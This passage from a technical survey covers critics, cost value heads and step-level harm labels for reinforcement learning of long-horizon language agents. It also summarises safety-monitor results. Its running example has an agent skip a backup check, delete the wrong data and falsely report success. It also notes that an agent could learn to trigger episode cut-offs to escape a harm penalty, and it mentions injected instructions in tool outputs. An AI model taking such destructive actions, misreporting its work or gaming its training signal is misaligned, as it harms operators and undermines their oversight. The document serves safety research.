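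The remedy is to train the critic on Monte Carlo outcomes from a fixed policy before training the agent, and to keep λ = 1 for the critic during the agent's training. With both changes, Yuan and colleagues raised PPO's score on a mathematics competition from 5.6 to 49.0.

### A bound on the error in a step's advantage

Even a well-trained critic has some error, and this error reaches the policy whenever the policy's own lambda is below 1. Ren and colleagues derive a limit on the damage this error can do with a turn-level critic. Their derivation is for task reward, but the algebra is the same for cost.

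Write each estimate as the true danger plus an error e_t. The TD error is then the TD error of a perfect critic plus e_{t+1} − e_t. The advantage at step t adds up the TD errors from there on with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. With a perfect critic, the later TD errors average zero, so the sum averages to the step's true advantage. The critic's errors add

−e_t + (1 − λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t−1)e_T) + λ^(T−t)e_{T+1}

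The last term is zero because nothing follows a finished episode and the head's value there is exactly 0. The first term, −e_t, is the same for every action the agent could take at that prefix, so it cancels on average in the policy update. That leaves the middle term. If no error is larger than ε, the middle term is at most

ε(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(T−t−1)) = ε(1 − λ^(T−t))

With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.95, the limit is 0.046 at the first step of a 50-turn episode, 0.011 five steps before the last, and 0 at the last. At λ = 1 the factor 1 − λ is zero, so every later prediction drops out, the advantage becomes C − V_t, and the only critic error left is the part that cancels. At λ = 0 the limit is the full ε at every step except the last. The rise in danger over a single step, used as a dense safety reward, is exactly the λ = 0 advantage, so it has the least protection against critic error.

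The bound depends on several assumptions:

- ε has to cover the worst prefix the agent can reach. If the head gives 0.10 where the true danger is 0.60, ε is at least 0.50, however accurate the head is elsewhere.
- The episode must really end. If a turn limit cuts it off, e_{T+1} stays in the sum.
- The true danger is that of the policy that produced the episodes, and the estimates stay fixed during the update.
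- The cancellation of −e_t holds on average over many samples, in an update without PPO's clipping.

When lambda is below 1, a value function biases the policy gradient if the errors in its later predictions depend on the action. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used without adding bias, even in this setting. Their derivation removes the prediction at the current prefix, as Ren and colleagues' does, but leaves the later predictions in the mixed returns.

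*Le Critique* (2026), a paper on critics for language models, advises against low lambdas for this reason and uses λ = 1 for both critic and policy. But zero bias does not guarantee the best training results, because C − V_t includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Ren and colleagues use λ = 1 for the critic and 0.80 per turn for the policy. In search tasks, 0.80 gave higher success rates than 0.60 or 0.85, though they ran each setting only once.

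A token-level critic can also be wrong within a turn. Ren and colleagues give an example of a four-token turn in which the first token decides whether the reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic is exact at the turn's boundaries, but between them it values the better choice at 0.35 and the worse one at 0.65. With a lambda of 0.8 per token, the better choice gets an advantage of −0.048 instead of the correct +0.05, so training favours the worse one. A turn-level advantage gives the better choice +0.05 because it uses only the boundary values.

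If a token-level critic and a turn-level critic have the same maximum error and the same lambda below 1, the worst-case penalty for critic error is at least √L times larger at token level, where L is the number of tokens in a turn. For 400-token turns, that is a factor of at least 20, but it compares guarantees, not measured errors. In the search experiments, turn-level credit alone beat standard token-level PPO by 0.66 to 2.49 percentage points on three benchmarks, and adding token-level differences around each turn's average gained another 2.04 to 6.28 points. Token-level information is therefore useful within a turn, but tokens are a poor unit for propagating a label back through a long episode.

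### Hidden facts and luck

The "true danger" in these equations is an average over everything not shown in the text, so *From Outcomes to Steps* treats the agent's history as a partial view of the environment's real state.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a directory. In 60% of runs there is no backup, so deletion causes harm, but the text does not show whether a backup exists. The agent deletes immediately half the time and otherwise checks for a backup first, which removes the danger. The correct estimate of the probability of harm before the step is therefore 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. The table gives the TD errors if the result is visible immediately, for a critic given only the text and for one also given the backup status.

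| Action | Backup | Share of runs | TD error, text only | TD error, backup known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | None | 30% | +0.70 | +0.50 |
| Deletes | Exists | 20% | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Checks first | None | 30% | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Checks first | Exists | 20% | −0.30 | 0.00 |

The critic that reads only the text gives the same value to a lucky deletion and a careful check. Its estimate is correct, and a better network would not help. Only the average over many runs, +0.30 for deleting and −0.30 for checking, measures the choice itself. Estimating the average for deleting to within 0.10 (two standard errors) takes about 96 deletions.

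In this example, a second estimate, made after the agent writes the command but before the command runs, separates the effect of the agent's choice from the effect of luck. The estimated danger first rises from 0.30 to 0.60, so the choice to delete gets +0.30 in every run. Once the command runs, the estimate moves to 1 or 0, and this change of +0.40 or −0.60 is due to whether a hidden backup exists.

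In a sandbox, the developer knows whether a backup exists and can also give the critic that information. The averages in the table stay the same, and the variance for deletions falls from 0.24 to 0.06. According to Wei and colleagues, such extra information adds no bias if, given the prefix, it is independent of the agent's current action. The backup meets this condition because its presence or absence was fixed before the episode began and the agent has seen no sign of it. A log of what the agent did next would not meet it, because the critic's "before" estimate would already reflect the deletion, and subtracting that estimate would remove blame that the agent deserved.

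The agent's later choices are another source of luck. Jiang and colleagues point out that a correct action can still lead to a bad outcome if the agent makes a mistake afterwards.

Bootstrapping can average out such luck only if different episodes have something in common. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove this for Markov chains with finitely many states, where the future depends only on the current state. In their example, 100 versions of a web page lead to the same checkout page. TD learning uses all the visitors who reach checkout to estimate the chance of a sale from there, while Monte Carlo learning evaluates each version using only its own visitors. In a simulated chain of 120 steps with five states per step, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's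 for the difference between two states' values, which is what an advantage measures.

If the state also recorded which version a visitor had seen, no two versions would share a checkout state, and TD would give the same answer as Monte Carlo. A language agent's prefix records the full history, so almost every prefix is unique, and bootstrapping can help only if the network gives similar prefixes similar values. But this causes errors when the prefixes differ in something that matters. A head that treats deletions with and without a backup check alike will overestimate the danger of the checked deletions and underestimate the danger of the unchecked ones.

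### Bias, variance and divergence

Papers on critics call training "unstable" for several reasons. Averaging over more episodes reduces the random scatter from variance but not the error from bias. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of a policy update as the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of episodes. With a bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.24, the two terms are equal at 96 episodes. At 9,600 episodes, the variance term is a hundred times smaller and the bias term is unchanged.

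Divergence means that repeated updates push the estimates further from the truth. Suppose a head has one adjustable number, w, and estimates the danger as w before a certain step and 2w after it, when the true danger is 0 at both points. A one-step update on this step alone moves w towards 2w. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 10% each time, and 50 updates take it from 0.01 to 1.17, which is too large to be a probability. If training also includes the next step, where the episode ends harmlessly, w shrinks by 30% per pass. Monte Carlo targets would shrink it in either case. Complete, recent episodes therefore protect against this failure. An output bounded between 0 and 1 also stops the estimate from growing without limit, though it could still get stuck near 1.

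With these distinctions, the claims about instability are easier to compare:

- Jiang and colleagues mean variance in the policy update when they call GRPO unstable. They add that the variance of outcomes can grow exponentially with length, but for a yes-or-no label it can never exceed 0.25. With a bounded reward, Wei and colleagues' upper limit on the variance of the gradient grows only in proportion to length.
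- Yuan and colleagues write that bootstrapped value targets "tend to be unstable". This is a claim about divergence, because the target moves with the network that is chasing it. The failure in their experiments, shorter answers and falling accuracy, came from bias.
- Qi and colleagues mean that the training reward fluctuates or collapses. Their training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.99, and they attribute the difference to critic errors that bias the advantages. Bounding the critic's predictions and then training it on Monte Carlo outcomes steadied the reward, even though the policy still used 0.99.
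- *From Outcomes to Steps* reports a critic whose loss fell, then rose again and fluctuated. That pattern does not identify the cause, since a changing policy can produce it too.

Reward can collapse for reasons other than the critic. Qi and colleagues' first PPO run collapsed at λ = 1, which uses no bootstrapping, and changing the clipping rule fixed it.

Bias is the hardest of the three to notice. In Qi and colleagues' runs with bootstrapped targets, the critic's predictions soon explained nearly all the variation in its targets, yet the policy's training remained unstable. The targets were largely the critic's own predictions, so a good fit showed only that those predictions were consistent with one another. A developer should therefore check a cost value head against observed harm labels, whatever targets it was trained on.

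### When harm is rare

An absolute error of 0.01 in a value estimate is small for an agent that succeeds at half its tasks, but it is ten times the true value if harm occurs once in 1,000 episodes. Across 1,000 episodes of 50 steps, spurious changes of 0.01 per step add up to 500 in absolute size, while the estimate rises by a total of about 1 in the one harmful episode. Averaging over many episodes partly cancels random changes but not systematic ones.

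Such errors barely change the usual training loss. If the true rate of harm is 0.001, a head that always predicts 0.001 has a mean squared error of 0.000999. One that always predicts 0 has 0.001000, and one that always predicts 0.011 has 0.001099. *From Outcomes to Steps* uses its success predictor only when it beats a constant prediction equal to the batch's success rate. The same rule would work poorly for rare harm. In a batch of 128 episodes, there is an 88% chance that none is harmful. The constant prediction is then 0 and has no error, so practically any nonzero danger estimate fails the test and the safety credit switches off.

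Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, emphasise that relative accuracy is what matters for rare events. Monte Carlo estimation often requires a number of episodes inversely proportional to the event's probability. Estimating a success rate of 0.5 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 100 episodes, while estimating a harm rate of 0.001 to the same relative accuracy takes 99,900.

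Cheng and Weare prove that temporal-difference (TD) learning can need far less data than counting the outcomes of full runs. Suppose harm requires three mistakes in a row, each with probability 0.1. A developer who can start 2,700 short runs at each of the three stages can estimate each probability separately and multiply them. These 8,100 short runs estimate the probability of harm as accurately as counting harmful outcomes in 99,900 full runs. But if every run has to start at the beginning, only about one in 100 reaches the third stage, and the developer again needs 99,900 runs. In Cheng and Weare's simulations, the error also depended on where runs started. When starting points were spread evenly over the states, the relative squared error grew more slowly than the cube of the number of states. When they were drawn according to how often the system visits each state, the error grew exponentially,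 and with 80 states the method usually produced no estimate.

Their proof applies to a finite list of states and to a version of TD that solves for all the estimates at once. They note that the ordinary version, which updates after each observation, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. A language agent's prefixes do not form a finite list, so the result does not carry over directly. The result still supports restarting the agent from saved prefixes close to the danger, provided the head can recognise the same kind of danger in different texts.

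Relative accuracy matters most early in an episode. A head with an error of 0.01 cannot detect a step that triples the danger from 0.001 to 0.003, but it would clearly detect a skipped backup check that raises the danger from 0.20 to 0.60.

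## What experiments show about learned critics on long episodes

Between December 2025 and November 2026, several research groups trained critics on tasks with many turns or very long answers. All the critics predict task reward, usually success or failure, not rare harm, so any conclusion about a cost value head is an inference from these results.

### When a critic beats a group comparison

Wei and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same update rule, so the methods differed only in how they computed advantages, and varied the batch size (the number of episodes per update). The tasks were two simulated control problems (a pendulum and a running robot), single-turn mathematics, and terminal work in which an agent runs commands in a sandbox. The terminal agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, could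 use up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and it used 26 to 30 turns on average. Its reward came from hidden tests on the sandbox's final state.

To stop the outcome's weight from shrinking in longer episodes, Wei and colleagues used length-adaptive lambda, a method from *VAPO*:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

Here H is the episode's length, in tokens for a language model, and α sets how much the policy's advantages rely on the observed outcome. The outcome's weight is smallest at the first token, where it is about e^(−1/α) for any long episode. This minimum is 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. With α = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.37 halfway through the episode. The critic always learned from Monte Carlo targets.

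The table gives the terminal agent's average score, in percent, on two benchmarks. The untrained model scored 18.0.

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped with small batches, but GRPO caught up at 2,048 episodes. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences. However, the same pattern appeared in mathematics, with three runs per setting. GRPO caught up with PPO at 256 episodes for α = 1.5 and at 1,024 for α = 0.5. It also overtook the heavily bootstrapped version, α = 0.1, at 1,024.

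GRPO needed larger batches to overtake PPO when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, GRPO led PPO with α = 0.1 at every batch size when episodes lasted 5 actions, but it needed at least 256 episodes per batch to lead at 25 actions and at least 65,536 at 200 actions. On the running robot with 200-action episodes, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 still led at 65,536 episodes per batch.

Wei and colleagues explain this with two numbers for each method. The alignment, c, measures how closely the method's average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of one episode's update divided by the squared size of the average update. With B episodes per batch, the expected match between an actual update and the ideal direction is approximately

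c / √(1 + ν/B)

As an invented example, suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. With 128 episodes, PPO's match is 0.27 and GRPO's is 0.18. The two are equal at about 4,300 episodes. With 40,000 episodes, GRPO's match is 0.95 and PPO's is 0.79, because a larger batch reduces noise but not the critic's bias. The ν assumed for GRPO is close to the noise scale measured on the running robot with 200 actions, which was 4,032, up from 144 with 5 actions.

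A critic also requires extra compute. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared, but even with all 50 included, PPO used less than half of GRPO's compute. At 2,048 episodes, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

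If only 1 in 1,000 episodes is harmful, 2,048 episodes contain about two harmful ones, so GRPO would probably need much larger batches to match a critic. But the critic would also have few harmful episodes to learn from. Wei and colleagues pretrained theirs on 16,000 terminal episodes, which at the same rate would include about 16 harmful ones for training a cost value head. The results therefore support using a critic for harm only if developers can find enough harmful episodes to train it.

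*Turn-PPO* reports a larger benefit from critics. It tested agents on simulated shopping and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and cannot undo a bad push. GRPO training crashed in three of five combinations of model and task, while PPO training never did. Computing advantages per turn instead of per token raised the average Sokoban reward from 1.93 to 2.29 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 2.90 to 3.74 for a 7-billion-parameter one. In shopping, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.03.

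GRPO improved steadily with batch size in the terminal experiments, so *Turn-PPO* goes too far in calling the crashes a fundamental limitation of GRPO in multi-turn tasks. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also trained language-model agents stably for 6,000 updates with one episode per task and no critic, though it acknowledges that a learned value model can refine credit across turns.

### How much weight to leave on the outcome

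*Le Critique* uses λ = 1 in all its main experiments, because errors in the critic then add noise but no bias.

A smaller experiment in the same paper weakens the argument. On reasoning puzzles with up to 8,192 tokens, λ = 0.999888 led to clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, averaged over two runs. At 8,192 tokens, this setting gives the outcome 40% of its full weight at the first token. Earlier studies often compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.95, which would reduce that weight to below 10^−182, so those comparisons could not have shown this effect.

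Qi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on a separate competition soon declined. With λ = 1, accuracy held but training was slower. They preferred a length-adaptive λ with α = 0.4.

The preferred lambdas look very different, but the weights they leave on the outcome are closer together:

| Source | Task | Setting | Outcome's weight at the first step or token |
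|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Mathematics | α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Wei and colleagues | Terminal work | α = 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.14 and 0.51 |
| *Turn-PPO* | Shopping, up to 10 turns | λ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 per turn | 0.35 |
| *Le Critique* | Reasoning puzzles | λ = 0.999888 per token | 0.40 |

A developer should therefore choose the weight at the first turn, then derive λ from that weight and the episode's length. To keep a weight of w at the first of T turns, λ must be w^(1/(T−1)). For w = 0.4, λ is 0.83 in a six-turn episode and 0.98 in a 50-turn one. The *Turn-PPO* setting would leave only 0.35% of the weight at the first of 50 turns.

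Rare harm is a reason to start closer to 1. With w = 0.4, an error of 0.01 in the head's estimates can throw off the first step's advantage by up to 0.006. If harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes, that is six times the average danger. Light bootstrapping also may not help much. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of these experiments supports using the rise in danger over a single step (λ = 0) as the whole training signal. The closest setting tested, α = 0.1, beat GRPO's average score in mathematics with batches of 4 and 16 episodes but trailed it by 2.0 points with batches of 1,024.

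### Critics that see what the agent cannot

Developers use the critic only in training, so it can read information that the agent never gets, which researchers call privileged information. *Le Critique* gives the same condition for avoiding bias as Wei and colleagues do, and a reference answer meets it.

The paper tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model in four settings, with two or three runs each. In the two reasoning-puzzle settings, the privileged critic saw the correct answer. In program input and output prediction, it saw the other answers in the group and their rewards. In Sudoku, where the agent fills one cell per turn over up to 32,768 tokens, it saw the solved grid. The privileged critic produced the highest reward in all four settings, with the largest gain in Sudoku. An ordinary critic did worse than the group average in Sudoku, probably because judging a half-filled grid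 requires solving much of the puzzle.

The benefits were smaller in other experiments. Wei and colleagues also compared mathematics critics with and without the reference solution. At the last token, the critic with the solution explained 97% of the variation in reward and the one without it explained 53%. Yet the trained models' validation scores differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size. Near the start of an answer, the two critics predicted about equally well, so the solution improved predictions too late to help with early choices. Qi and colleagues found that the reference answer sped up learning on a large set of problems but led to earlier overfitting on a small one. With rewards based on a grading rubric, showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

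For harm, the most useful privileged information is probably the sandbox's true state. In the disk-space example, this would include whether a working backup exists, which volume serves live users, and what the operator authorised. The critic could also read the test that sets C, much as the terminal critics read the grading tests and the target state.

The developer should record this state just before each step, so that it includes everything the agent has done so far, even effects missing from the text, but not the action it is about to take. If the deletion at step 5 returns an ordinary success message, a critic given this record still estimates 1.00 before step 6, because the record shows that the data is gone. The final report then avoids the 0.40 penalty it would get from a critic that reads only the text.

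A critic that uses privileged information needs its own pass over the text, with that information added. It cannot be a small head on the policy's own hidden states, because the policy would then have to read the information too. In *Le Critique*, runs with a critic used 1.5 to 2 times as many machines as runs without one. Developers also could not reuse a privileged critic to monitor live systems where the extra information is missing.

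*Le Critique* also proposes TETHER, which takes a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the mean reward of the other episodes in the group. It sets the critic's weight by how well the mixture predicted recent rewards. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but did worse than the group average in Sudoku.

Fitting the critic's share on each batch would work poorly when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 episodes is harmful, 88% of 128-episode batches contain no harmful episode. In those batches, the group means predict the labels perfectly, so the critic's fitted share is 0. Its average share across all batches therefore could not exceed about 0.12.

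### Starting and updating the critic

An untrained critic can make a policy collapse at the start of training. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate smartphone apps, with another model judging whether each attempt succeeded. The reward was between 0 and 1, but a randomly initialised critic could predict values outside that range, and the policy collapsed immediately.

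Training the critic alone for the first 30 steps prevented this, and so did starting its output at a constant 0.1. The constant also led to faster learning, because the policy could start improving at once. The paper recommends combining it with a warm-up in case the constant is wrong. These tests covered only eight tasks.

The observed rate of harm is the natural initial prediction for a cost value head. Starting at 0.1 would be a poor choice if the true rate were 0.001. Setting the length of the warm-up in updates could also be misleading, because those updates may include few harmful episodes. The critics in *Le Critique* had 20 warm-up updates of at most 128 episodes each, or up to 2,560 episodes in total. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, that many episodes would include only two or three harmful ones. It would be better to continue the warm-up until the head has learned from a set number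 of harmful episodes and predicts harm in new episodes better than a constant does.

Qi and colleagues tested critic design on 1,460 mathematics problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a set, so failure indicates a fault in the method. They kept the critic's predictions within the reward range by passing the output z through an arctangent. For rewards from 0 to 1, the prediction is

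V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

This formula works poorly when harm is rare. Predicting a danger of 0.001 requires a z of about −318, where V is so flat that a harmful episode would barely change the estimate under squared-error loss. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), gives the same prediction at z = −6.9, and with cross-entropy loss a harmful episode still produces a strong correction. *Le Critique* used a classification loss for its success-or-failure rewards and reported a small improvement over squared error in early tests.

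Qi and colleagues also stopped normalising advantages. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean advantage of each batch and divide by the standard deviation. Near the end of training, when most answers are correct, this turns small errors into large updates. Using the raw advantages reduced overfitting on the small problem set and helped modestly on a larger one. The case for raw advantages should be stronger for harm, because most batches would contain no harmful episodes, so differences in their cost advantages would mainly reflect errors in the head. If those advantages had a standard deviation of 0.002, normalising would multiply them by 500.

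The full recipe also worked at larger scale, on about 40,000 problems and with two 30-billion-parameter models. One of these models stopped improving after 100 steps with an older critic recipe but kept improving with the new one. All of these tasks were single-turn.

The critic must also keep up with a changing policy. *Turn-PPO* found that the critic's learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes instability mainly to the policy and critic depending on each other. Its method updates the two at different rates and freezes the critic's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. *Li²SAO* (2026), a reproduction of the method, made two critic updates for each policy update. It reports that the original experiments found larger gradients and lower accuracy when the whole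 critic was trained.

### Cheap playouts instead of a trained critic

*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a position's value by simulating many games from it to the end and averaging the results. The 4-billion-parameter model needed 3 to 6 seconds per move, too slow to do this for every position, so a random player finished the games instead. In the number puzzle 2048, the random player could complete more than 1,000 games in under three seconds. The average gives a steady estimate, which the PPO version of the method mixes with a trained critic's estimate.

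The model first learned from examples of planning ahead, which raised its 2048 score from 721 to 3,335. Reinforcement learning with the simulated values raised it further to 4,504. In Sokoban, the average number of boxes placed rose from 0.39 to 0.72 and then to 0.94. The second gain in each game includes the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Yu and colleagues also compared training with and without the simulated values, and scores were higher with them in both games.

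A random player's actions are a poor basis for estimating how dangerous an agent is. On a server, most random commands would fail, and those that succeeded could do damage that the agent would never do. A smaller language model trained to imitate the agent would be a better substitute, but the danger estimates would still reflect the smaller model's behaviour rather than the agent's.

### Episodes that stop before the end

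Some episodes stop early because a device crashes or the network fails, so the outcome is unknown. The usual solution is to use the critic's estimate of the future rewards. Beechey and colleagues compared this with treating the episode as finished and setting its future value to zero. Their phone agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate when the value was set to zero. They suggest that a "predictable, pessimistic bias" may be safer than an unreliable estimate.

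Zero is pessimistic for task reward because it means failure. For danger it is optimistic, because it means certain safety. Suppose the disk-space episode crashes just after the agent skips the backup check at step 4. The danger was 0.20 before that step and 0.60 after it. The credit for skipping the check depends on the value that replaces the missing future:

| Value after the crash | TD error for skipping the check |
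|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 |
| The head's estimate, 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.80 |

If the value after a cut-off is set to zero, skipping the check earns the same credit as running it. An agent that could trigger a cut-off itself would also learn to trigger one after taking a risk.

Setting the value to 1 would preserve the pessimism but create false alarms. If 1% of episodes crashed and 0.1% ended in harm, there would be about ten false harm labels for every real one, and the head would mainly learn to predict crashes.

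Unlike a crash, a turn limit really does end the episode if the same limit applies in deployment. The developer can then inspect the sandbox, record C and correctly assume no further harm. In the terminal experiments, an agent that reached a limit received zero reward without any test of its work. A developer training for safety would need to run the harm test on those episodes too.

After a crash, the best option is to restore the last saved state and finish the episode. If that is impossible, the developer can exclude the episode from the head's Monte Carlo training and use the head's own estimate for the policy's advantages. But someone should first check what caused the crash, because it may itself be harm the agent caused, for example by deleting system files.

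### Settings for a cost value head

The middle column lists what researchers measured with task reward. The last column is inference, because no one has published a test of rare harm over long episodes in any of these settings.

| Choice | Measured with task reward | Inferred for a cost value head |
|---|---|---|
| Critic or group comparison | A critic helped the terminal agent at 128 and 512 episodes per update, but not at 2,048 | Use a critic if there are enough harmful episodes to train it |
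| Critic's target | Monte Carlo targets made training steadier in mathematics | Use the observed label C |
| Policy's lambda | Preferred settings left the outcome a weight of 0.08 to 0.51 at the start | Start at 1, and lower it only once the head's errors are small compared with the rate of harm |
| Output and loss | Bounded predictions steadied training, and a classification loss helped slightly | Use a logistic output with cross-entropy |
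| Starting value | A constant 0.1 or a warm-up prevented collapse | Start at the observed harm rate, and warm up until the head has seen enough harmful episodes |
| Hidden information | It helped in all four *Le Critique* settings but made little difference in mathematics for Wei and colleagues | Give the critic the sandbox's state just before each step |
| Advantage scaling | Raw advantages reduced overfitting | Do not normalise cost advantages within a batch |
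| Crashed episodes | A future value of zero beat the critic's estimate | Do not use zero; finish the episode or use the head's estimate |

Many of the experiments track explained variance, the share of the variation in reward that the critic predicts, but checking these choices also requires a different measure. Ren and colleagues point out that explained variance depends on how much the rewards vary as well as on the critic's accuracy. In a batch without harmful episodes, the labels do not vary, so the figure is undefined. If 1 in 1,000 episodes is harmful, a developer would have to pool many batches, about 50,000 episodes in total, to collect 50 harmful ones.

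## Labelling the steps of a harmful episode

A safety process reward model, unlike a cost value head, needs training data that show which steps of a harmful episode were unsafe. A test of the sandbox's final state cannot provide this information.

### What an unsafe verdict leaves open

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a model that judges whether an agent's episode is safe. The paper defines an episode as unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe. An agent that receives a malicious instruction and refuses it has still behaved safely.

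A safe verdict therefore means that every step was safe, but an unsafe verdict gives little information about which steps were unsafe. It leaves 2^6 − 1 = 63 possible combinations of unsafe steps in a six-step episode, and about 10^15 in a 50-step episode.

The verdict also differs from the harm label C, which records an outcome. If the agent skips the backup check but happens to cause no harm, the episode is unsafe even though C = 0.

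Harm that comes from a combination of steps is harder for the rule to detect. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. A judge that looks at one step at a time finds nothing unsafe, so the rule labels the episode safe.

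The rule works here only if the judge also reads the prefix, which shows that creating the link is unsafe because the folder contains an internal file. If the agent had shared the folder first and moved the file in afterwards, the move would have been the unsafe step. A step label therefore applies to an action together with its prefix, and a developer cannot reuse it for the same action after a different prefix.

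Marking only the last step leaves out the earlier steps that made it dangerous. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep more of this information in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They labelled more than 1,300 episodes with one primary cause each and, for some unsafe actions, an ordered chain of other contributing events. For the shared file, such a record could include finding and moving it. The primary cause can also be an event outside the agent's own actions, such as the tool output containing injected instructions in the paper's illustration. Training cannot penalise a tool output, so the developer still has to find the step where the agent acted on it.

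### Copying the episode label to every step

The method that takes the least work gives every step the label of its episode. This is correct for a cost value head, because the copied label is the Monte Carlo target, but it wrongly labels some safe steps as unsafe when the model is meant to judge each step. The average copied label for a step is the danger after that step, which is 0.02 for listing disk usage, 0.20 for gaining write access and 1.00 for the final report. The model would therefore learn to forecast harm, as the value head already does, and would rate the report as badly as the deletion, although the report destroyed nothing.

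Balancing the data makes this worse. If a developer repeats harmful disk-space episodes until they make up half the training set, each step's odds of being labelled 1 rise by a factor of 49. The average label becomes 0.50 for listing disk usage, 0.60 for opening the directory and 0.92 for gaining write access.

### Reading the finished episode

An annotator who reads the whole episode can identify the step at fault more precisely, but needs a definition of what to look for. Lin and colleagues use the first hazard step, the earliest step whose action would trigger a concrete hazardous outcome or transition if the agent carried it out. A language model proposed labels for each step under rules specific to each benchmark, and two people independently reviewed the labels.

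DreamGuard is a guardrail that should warn before the hazard, so Lin and colleagues also give earlier steps a decaying label. If the hazard is at step h, a step t up to K steps before it receives

exp(−(h − t − 1)/ρ)

where ρ sets how fast the label fades. The step just before the hazard gets exp(0) = 1, the same as the hazard itself. The formula considers only distance. If the agent had checked the date between skipping the backup check and deleting the data, checking the date would have received the full label. That may be acceptable for an early warning, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

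Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, mark three landmarks in each unsafe episode:

- The signal is the first agent action that reveals the risk to someone who sees only the prefix and the proposed action. A risky request from the user does not count.
- The boundary is the first action that is itself unsafe. Gathering harmless information does not cross it merely because something unsafe happens later.
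- The last preventable step is the last point at which stopping the agent still averts the harm. An attempt at an irreversible action counts even if it fails.

The landmarks determine what a safety monitor should do at each step. It should let the agent continue until the signal appears, then ask for clarification until the agent reaches the boundary, and stop the agent at any step from the boundary through the last preventable step. Later steps get no label.

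The table applies these schemes to the disk-space episode. The early-warning column uses ρ = 2 and K ≥ 4, both chosen for illustration.

| Step | Action | Copied label | First hazard | Early warning | Monitor should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists disk usage | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | Continue |
| 2 | Opens a directory | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | Continue |
| 3 | Gains write access to production | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | Ask |
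| 4 | Skips the backup check | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Stop |
| 5 | Deletes the wrong data | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Stop |
| 6 | Reports success | 1 | 0 | 0 | No label |

Some of these entries depend on facts outside the episode. The boundary falls at step 4 only if a rule requires the backup check. Without such a rule, it moves to step 5, and the monitor should ask at step 4. If the operator had authorised write access, step 3 would be at most a weak signal. Neither scheme accounts for the false report at step 6, because the harm has already happened by then, so a developer who wants to train honesty has to label it separately.

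When training an agent, it is probably best to start the penalty at the boundary. In the steps between the signal and the boundary, the agent should be cautious, but it has not yet done anything wrong.

### What the hazard and landmark labels achieved

Both groups used their labels to train monitors, so their results do not show how an agent would learn from them.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Judging from the published percentages, the test set had only about 30 unsafe episodes. On ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 34.8% of unsafe episodes.

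DreamGuard's successful interventions on SafetyDrift came 3.63 steps early on average, which Lin and colleagues treat as a strength. Gu and colleagues consider an intervention too early if it comes two or more steps before the last preventable step, because it halts harmless work. Their 8-billion-parameter monitor first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.3% of 1,260 unsafe episodes and missed 10.9%. Across five benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter monitor let 27.6% of unsafe episodes through and left 80.0% of safe ones undisturbed. StepGuard, the best earlier open monitor, let 32.7% of unsafe episodes through and left 78.5% of safe ones undisturbed.

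Gu and colleagues also varied how training used the rewards. When they scored each monitoring run as a whole, the monitor missed 31.5% of unsafe episodes. Rewarding each step but comparing it with steps from the whole task raised the miss rate to 34.8%, so a denser reward alone did not help. Routine steps differ so much from dangerous ones that comparing them reveals little about either decision. Comparing only responses to the same prefix lowered the miss rate to 26.4%, but the share of safe episodes left undisturbed also fell, from 73.4% to 70.1%.

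### Labels that use hindsight

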